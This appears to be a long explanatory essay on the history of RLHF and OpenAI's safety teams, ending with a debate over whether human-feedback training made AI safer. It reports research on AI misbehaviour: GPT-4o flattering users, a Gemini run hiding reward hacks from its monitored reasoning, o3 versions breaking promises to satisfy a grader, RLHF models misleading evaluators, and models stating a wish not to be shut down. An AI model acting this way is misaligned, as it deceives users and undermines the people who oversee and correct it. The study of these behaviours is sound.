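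The main change from InstructGPT was that ChatGPT was trained on dialogues. Human trainers wrote new dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the bot. It then picked one of the bot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated the ranking and PPO stages several times.

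ChatGPT also corrected some users and refused some requests, which InstructGPT seldom did. OpenAI asked both models about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought if he had come.

ChatGPT still often gave confident false answers, and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate human answers could mislead it, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, not what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer states a fact the model has never learned, the model may learn to state things it doesn't know.

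ChatGPT's answers were also too long. OpenAI blamed this on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and on over-optimization, which its researchers had measured in 2020.

### What was left of the early methods

InstructGPT's training combined parts of several earlier projects:

| | Games and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labelers do | Pick the better of two clips | Pick the best of four texts | Rank four to nine answers |
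| Separate reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL penalty | None | Against the starting model | Against the imitation model |
| When labels arrive | Throughout training | Before or throughout training | In batches, mostly on imitation models' answers |
| Human demonstrations | None | None for the main models | The whole first stage |

OpenAI kept human comparisons and the separate reward model from the 2017 work, and the KL penalty from 2019. It dropped continuous labeling, which had limited reward hacking in Atari but proved hard to manage with GPT-2. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in several rounds, which kept some of the benefit of continuous labeling.

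### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model was optional. Under a KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy's probabilities for any reward. The paper rearranged the formula to calculate the reward from the policy's probabilities, since any policy is the best one for some reward. The implied reward for an answer is high if the policy gives that answer more probability than the starting model did.

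A developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the comparison formula and train the policy directly:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)])

Before training, π and ρ are the same, so the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with β at 1 the predicted chance rises to 80 percent and the loss falls to 0.22.

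Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much simpler than PPO because training doesn't require the policy to generate new answers or a second network to score them. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of texts, summarizing, and holding short dialogues.

The drawback of this simplicity is that DPO, in its standard form, learns from a fixed set of comparisons, usually between answers from the starting model. If training leads the policy to produce new kinds of answers, nobody has judged them. The Pong agents of 2017 had the same problem.

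### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward signal based on these marks. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what followed.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health, and that many more of them were using ChatGPT for personal advice than a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

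OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

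OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release:

- Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- It gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone.

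The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial with users was a poor safeguard in this case because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the model had just trained on. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well in such a trial.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

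In 2019, careless labelers probably taught GPT-2 to copy. The people who pressed thumbs-up on GPT-4o, by contrast, were reporting what they liked. What they liked at that moment was sometimes bad for them, so better screening of labelers would not have solved the problem.

### Human feedback in current training

Developers now use several kinds of reward in post-training, which covers everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of errors in rewards, distinguishes three main types:

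| Reward | What produces the score | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A reward model trained on people's comparisons | Tone, helpfulness and other matters of judgment | Labels are expensive, and policies exploit the reward model |
| Verifiable reward | A program that checks the answer or runs tests | Mathematics and programming | Many tasks have no answer a program can check |
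| Rubric | An AI judge that applies a list of written criteria | Open-ended tasks such as reports | The score is only as good as the judge |

The Chinese lab DeepSeek has moved far from the methods of 2022. It trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had found that the model being trained may exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

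Rules can't grade an essay, however. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward model with the model being trained. The model uses a rubric to reason about an answer before scoring it, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But the model may miss faults in an answer for the same reason that it wrote them.

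Other developers rely on written specifications. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, a long document on how they should behave and what they should value. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses such principles to criticize and revise its own answers, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on human feedback alone. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it considers several things when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users.

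*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. The study used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions.

These systems still use people's comparisons, though often less directly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used them to train a model that writes rubrics for judging research reports. Suppose one report scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and another scores 5 and 8. A rubric that counts accuracy double gives them averages of 7 and 6, while one that counts clarity double gives 6 and 7. If people preferred the first report, only the rubric that favors accuracy earns the reward. The researchers also rewarded rubrics that another AI system rated as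 well written, but the comparisons were the only part of the reward that came directly from people's opinions of the reports.

Rubrics don't end reward hacking either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI judges are often imprecise, and that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that stays the same throughout training. The paper proposes a method that needs no new human labels, but it still used human comparisons to test whether the method had improved the model's creative writing. People preferred the trained model to the original 70.5 percent of the time.

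## What happened to the team after 2019

Irving moved to DeepMind after the GPT-2 project, and Christiano took over the language team. The three OpenAI researchers who had written the 2017 preference paper all left the company later, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Christiano's team produced the 2020 summarization paper, which he later described as polishing the 2019 result until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and built InstructGPT. The others started on tasks, such as summarizing novels, where people need an AI system to handle some of the subtasks.

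Amodei left at the end of 2020. OpenAI announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project was Anthropic, which they founded in 2021. Its founders also included Tom Brown, from the 2017 paper; Jack Clark, who had written up the boat race with Amodei; and Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

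Christiano left at the start of 2021, to return to theory, he said, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Jan Leike took over Christiano's team. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modeling, according to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

### Two kinds of alignment work

When part of the language team moved to products, the work of improving models that customers already use began to separate from the work of preparing for systems whose output people can't judge. Product work has real prompts to train on, and researchers can quickly measure its success by whether people prefer the new model's answers. Success in the other work is much harder to measure, because an answer that fools the judge looks the same as a good one.

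The people still overlapped. Christiano and Leike both worked on InstructGPT, and Leike's team continued to do some of each kind of work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists the team's three lines of research: training AI systems on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. Products could use the first almost immediately, but the other two were mostly for later.

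### The methods at other organizations

Anthropic started with people who had developed RLHF and soon used it on its own models. In April 2022 it described an assistant trained on human comparisons, with new labels and another round of training about once a week. This was similar to the continuous labeling of 2017, which OpenAI had found hard to manage with GPT-2. That December Anthropic replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with comparisons made by a model following written principles, but kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

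DeepMind had been a partner from the beginning, so its researchers already knew the methods. Irving's group there trained Sparrow on human feedback, and other DeepMind researchers later tested debate. Irving then became chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, where he continued to study the theory of debate and how it fails.

Beth Barnes, who had worked on OpenAI's debate experiments with human players, built a team at the Alignment Research Center to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The team became METR in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI brought it in to investigate OpenAI's own models.

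### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI created a separate team for the longer-term work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever led the team, and Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it. Other teams at OpenAI continued to work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

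The announcement said RLHF would not be enough, because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Amplification and debate were attempts to solve this problem in 2018. Leike told Filan that such methods were a natural continuation of RLHF.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. The pledge was large, but if OpenAI's total later tripled, the same amount would be less than 7 percent of it.

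The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run many copies of it to work on aligning stronger systems. Leike expected to hand over one type of task at a time. If AI does 99 percent of the work, the same number of people can produce about 100 times as much research. To check that the automated researcher was safe, the team planned to search its behavior and internal workings for problems. The team also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

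Filan objected that a system able to solve misalignment would have to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about misalignment, which might already make it dangerous. Leike replied that the system could do small, separate tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment, and wouldn't need long-term goals of its own. He said people could reward a suggestion if it looked better than what they would have thought of, without waiting years to see how the research turned out.

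This makes the system less dangerous, but it brings back the older difficulty that people reward whatever looks good to them.

Leike was more convincing about the alignment tax. Unlike a chatbot, an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market, so its developers can accept a large loss of ability in exchange for a system they trust.

He also argued that automation would help alignment more than it helped the rest of AI research, because the alignment field was much smaller. Suppose 30 people work on alignment and 300 on making AI more capable, and each group gains the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. But this assumes that both groups get the same amount of computing power. If it is divided in proportion to staff, the ratio doesn't change, so his argument depended heavily on the pledge.

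### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known result came in December 2023, from Collin Burns and colleagues. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a system far smarter than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people:

1. They trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task.
2. The weak model labeled new questions, making many mistakes.
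3. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels.
4. They compared the result with GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

The measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

recovered share = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, GPT-4 with correct labels 90 percent, and GPT-4 with weak labels 75 percent, the recovered share is half. (These numbers are invented.)

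On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to do, and it didn't copy all of their mistakes. Changing the training to let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised the share to nearly 80 percent and brought its performance close to GPT-3.5's.

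The result was much worse on the task that matters most to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. GPT-4 recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on this task. A reward model trained by people who struggle to judge the answers may therefore not judge them much better than those people do.

The comparison with people is also inexact. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks in the experiment, while a future system may have abilities that no human text describes. Human mistakes may be easier to learn, as the copied summaries of 2019 suggest.

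### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

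Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer joint statement, Brockman and Altman defended the company's safety record and acknowledged that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI. Neither response addressed the complaint about computing power in detail.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same research, including work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Schulman followed in August. He said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. In early 2025, he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup.

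Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of OpenAI, estimated that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety work several times:

| Team | Main job | What happened |
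|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to align systems much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams |
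| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from new models | OpenAI reportedly split it up in July 2026, though the company disputes this |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as a team created to promote OpenAI's mission. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, but it was not a technical research group and had little in common with that team. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

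According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI moved the Preparedness team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. In early August OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so the company was still making decisions based on such risks.

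Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, also left in July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Gizmodo notes that she is also head of alignment. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

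Chen argued that safety staff inside research would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team has less power to delay a product if it reports to the people building it. The GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI released despite its expert testers' doubts, gives the critics some support.

Automating alignment research remained a goal after the team that set it no longer existed. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was still urging progress on it in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

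### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the lead author of the 2022 analysis of the KL penalty and had worked on RLHF at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for misalignment. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, with Korbak as METR's technical contact.

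OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons for the firings (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

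The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in separate posts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was going on.
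- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

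They also denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. The dispute is partly about what the rules were. Wang acknowledges opening the email and Korbak acknowledges talking to METR at length, but both say they followed the company's norms at the time. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied its existing policies or tightened them afterward.

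The letter raised a more practical fear, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what outside evaluators could see. By late autumn the company had not ended that work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot program that places evaluators from METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations inside the company.

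## Did the human-feedback work make AI safer?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published an essay defending the work he had done on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Some people who worried about AI's dangers had come to think the method did more harm than good. They argued that it sped up the industry, hid bad behavior without removing it, and taught models to please whoever judged them. Several of these critics replied in the comments.

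### Christiano's defense

Christiano argued that researchers can't work productively on the harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solutions. A warning that RLHF will fail on very capable systems persuades few people if nobody has tried RLHF, especially while existing models misbehave in ordinary ways that it would fix. Building the method also lets researchers test their predictions about how it fails. He thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously when it could have been running experiments.

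He also pointed out that more ambitious methods, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, need the same parts, because they too learn a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. He thought practical experience would help even if later methods were quite different. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of these plans were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the labelers, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

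DeepMind's 2026 debate training supports the point about shared parts. It used reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts, although the judge was another AI model rather than a reward model trained on human choices.

The timing of the work is harder to defend. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working with much smaller models than they did. He accepted that this mistake supported what he considered the strongest argument against the value of his work. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that suited small models.

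### Did it speed up AI?

One critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. The critic said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and credited most of this to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano disagreed about the cause. He replied that ChatGPT's underlying model was considerably stronger than GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public and made it easy to use. He added that people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought supervised training on good dialogues, with no reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

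The evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. Labelers clearly preferred it to a model trained only by imitation, but customers also used several OpenAI models trained without reinforcement learning.

A month later the critic offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test case. It called itself Sydney and had become notorious for hostile replies to users. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, supervised training had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell, while RLHF had produced ChatGPT, the fastest-growing consumer product on record.

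This is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's training. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, and earlier models trained without RLHF did not. But the example exposes a gap in Christiano's reply. A third commenter suggested that RLHF may improve good answers only slightly while doing much more to prevent terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the terrible answers, and an average preference score is a poor measure of them.

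Christiano also replied that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The critic was not convinced, because Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have avoided the work if colleagues had warned him. The critic also claimed that no other lab working on AI capabilities had its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. But DeepMind, a partner in the 2017 work, had trained Sparrow on human feedback before ChatGPT came out.

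The two sides were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. They then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT:

| | Estimated speed-up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | Much of the investment would have come anyway |
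| The critic | 8 to 16 weeks | The extra money went more directly toward AGI, and might have started a race |

These figures cover the whole product, including its interface and its stronger base model. Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10.

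He also doubted that holding back would have gained much, because if people underestimate AI for longer, investment grows more slowly at first and then more abruptly once they realize it. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he valued extra time in 2018 less than extra time later. This argument is plausible but convenient, since it could excuse almost any acceleration. It also depends on people using the later time well.

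Christiano conceded that a stronger charge against safety researchers was that they had done harm by helping to train language models at all. He saw RLHF as a side issue. The team's history is a reason to take this charge seriously, because Amodei and other safety researchers had helped build GPT-2, partly to have a better model for their own experiments. The models became capable through scaling, and RLHF then made them easier to use.

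### Did it hide problems?

Because people can reward only what they can see, a model trained on their approval may stop only the bad behavior that looks bad to them. Critics worried that RLHF would give developers a false sense of security by removing the visible symptoms that might have warned them.

Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also train a model on the judgments of a deliberately weak evaluator and have a stronger one check the results. This produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisor, which the stronger evaluator can catch. On the concern about false security, he thought that without RLHF, developers would patch superficial problems in some other way.

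Google published a useful test of this worry in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward:

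| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61 percent |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26 percent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen much less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the model had improved. If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 percent rise, the number of silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

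Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward could not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably explains why they stopped in the first. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and one pair of runs isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The result supports the critics' basic mechanism, but it isn't specific to RLHF. The model apparently learned to leave out whatever lowered its reward, and the incentive would have been the same whether the reward came from a person, a program or another AI model. The problem arose because the reward depended on text that developers use as a warning sign. Developers who use automatic tests can still make this particular mistake, and those who use RLHF avoid it if they apply it only to final answers.

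Avoiding RLHF would not stop reasoning from becoming harder to monitor, because other kinds of training can have the same effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Better prediction of text in pretraining also helps a model solve problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI used these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, and expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

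Google's experiment also gives some support to Christiano's reply. The researchers could count the silent hacks in programming tasks because they could also recognize a hack by looking at the solution itself. Silent hacks would be much harder to count in a task where the only evidence of a good answer is that people approve of it.

### Did it teach models to please their judges?

If the reward favors what developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and a model that only pursues reward will both score well in training. Similarly, a student who wants to understand a subject and one who only wants good marks may write identical exams, but they behave differently when the marking scheme is wrong or nobody is marking.

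Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One of their tests went like this:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty.
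2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted.
4. They had both copies promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave them a programming task that they could complete only by breaking the promise.

This is how often each copy broke its promise:

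| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended almost entirely on that belief, even though in the other condition it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted it to be honest. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where a model could succeed only by falsifying records.

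If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may reasonably treat that as evidence of what users like. To rule out this simpler explanation, Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preference against another authority's in each set of documents. They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the late version followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

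Models that learn to hack their rewards seem to adjust their behavior more to what they believe about the grader. The researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that others had trained to hack its rewards. On one choice of coding style, changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behavior by 33 percentage points and the copy's by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

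The grader in these experiments is a program that scores code, so the results are evidence about reinforcement learning in general. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI gave that model safety training. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

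In RLHF, a person, or a model of a person, grades the AI's outputs. Christiano agreed in the comments that models trained this way will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, including by manipulating them. This happened in a mild form with the 2025 GPT-4o update, when a signal based on users' approval helped make the model flatter them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence. People had a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was not correct more often, and people accepted more of its wrong answers. Nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. With more time, people might have caught some of the errors, but labelers in ordinary training also work under time pressure.

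### Would imitation have been safer?

Some critics preferred models that only imitate human writing. Such a model produces text that a person might have written, which limits how strange its behavior can get. Reinforcement learning removes that limit by pushing the model toward whatever earns approval. The 2019 team added the KL penalty partly to counter this.

Christiano thought the comparison was probably wrong for models of equal usefulness. To get useful work from an imitation model, a developer has to steer it toward the outputs of capable, goal-directed people, which brings back many of the same dangers. He expected the difference in safety to be small and wanted experiments to settle the question.

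The evidence that critics cited in 2023 was weaker than it seemed. They pointed to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that gave oddly uniform answers, but a commenter noted that OpenAI had trained it on good examples without RLHF. They also cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down, but large models without RLHF had expressed much the same wish.

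### Which flaws can better practice fix?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the method's problems by whether developers could solve them within RLHF. They called a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Their list covers the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. These are some of the problems with the feedback:

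| Problem | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers don't represent the people affected | Tractable | About half of InstructGPT's surveyed labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi |
| Labelers make careless mistakes | Tractable | Pay per item encourages people to cut corners |
| Labelers can't see everything relevant | Tractable | A robot hand only appeared to grasp an object |
| A labeler deliberately corrupts the data | Tractable | Someone rewards harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears |
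| People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, with no time limit |
| People can be misled | Fundamental | A confident wrong answer gets a higher rating |
| Good feedback costs more | Fundamental | A fixed budget buys fewer labels if each one covers a long conversation |

OpenAI's experience fits the tractable half of the table. Better-paid and better-trained labelers largely ended the copying of 2019, and a few white lines helped labelers see that the robot's grasp was false. But Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the line between the two halves isn't sharp. Extra camera angles solve the robot's problem, but a labeler with no time to read the evidence for a legal argument can judge it little better than one who has no access to the evidence.

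The fundamental problems all get worse as models' tasks get harder, which is why the team had turned to debate and amplification. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should combine RLHF with other safety measures so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. They also said RLHF has an advantage over hand-written rewards, which are often easier to exploit.

### What experiments can settle

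Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can test. They can train the same model with and without reinforcement learning and compare how many good and dangerous answers each version gives. They can measure whether people accept more false claims after RLHF, and whether safety training removes a model's tendency to produce whatever graders reward or only teaches it what they currently check. Christiano considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments might justify a 50 percent probability that they would, but not 90 percent.

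Whether training on human judgments can ever produce a safe system affects the value of the early work. Some critics believed it never could, however much researchers improved it. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if it were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would disappear. RLHF would then have been a first step toward methods that could never make a system safe.

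The argument over speed is mostly about when another lab would have built a ChatGPT if the safety team had not existed from 2017 to 2022, which nobody can test. Christiano thought that technology follows underlying trends, so one group's absence changes little, while his critic thought that more depends on particular people and decisions. This difference also affects how much they would expect anyone to have achieved with the extra weeks.
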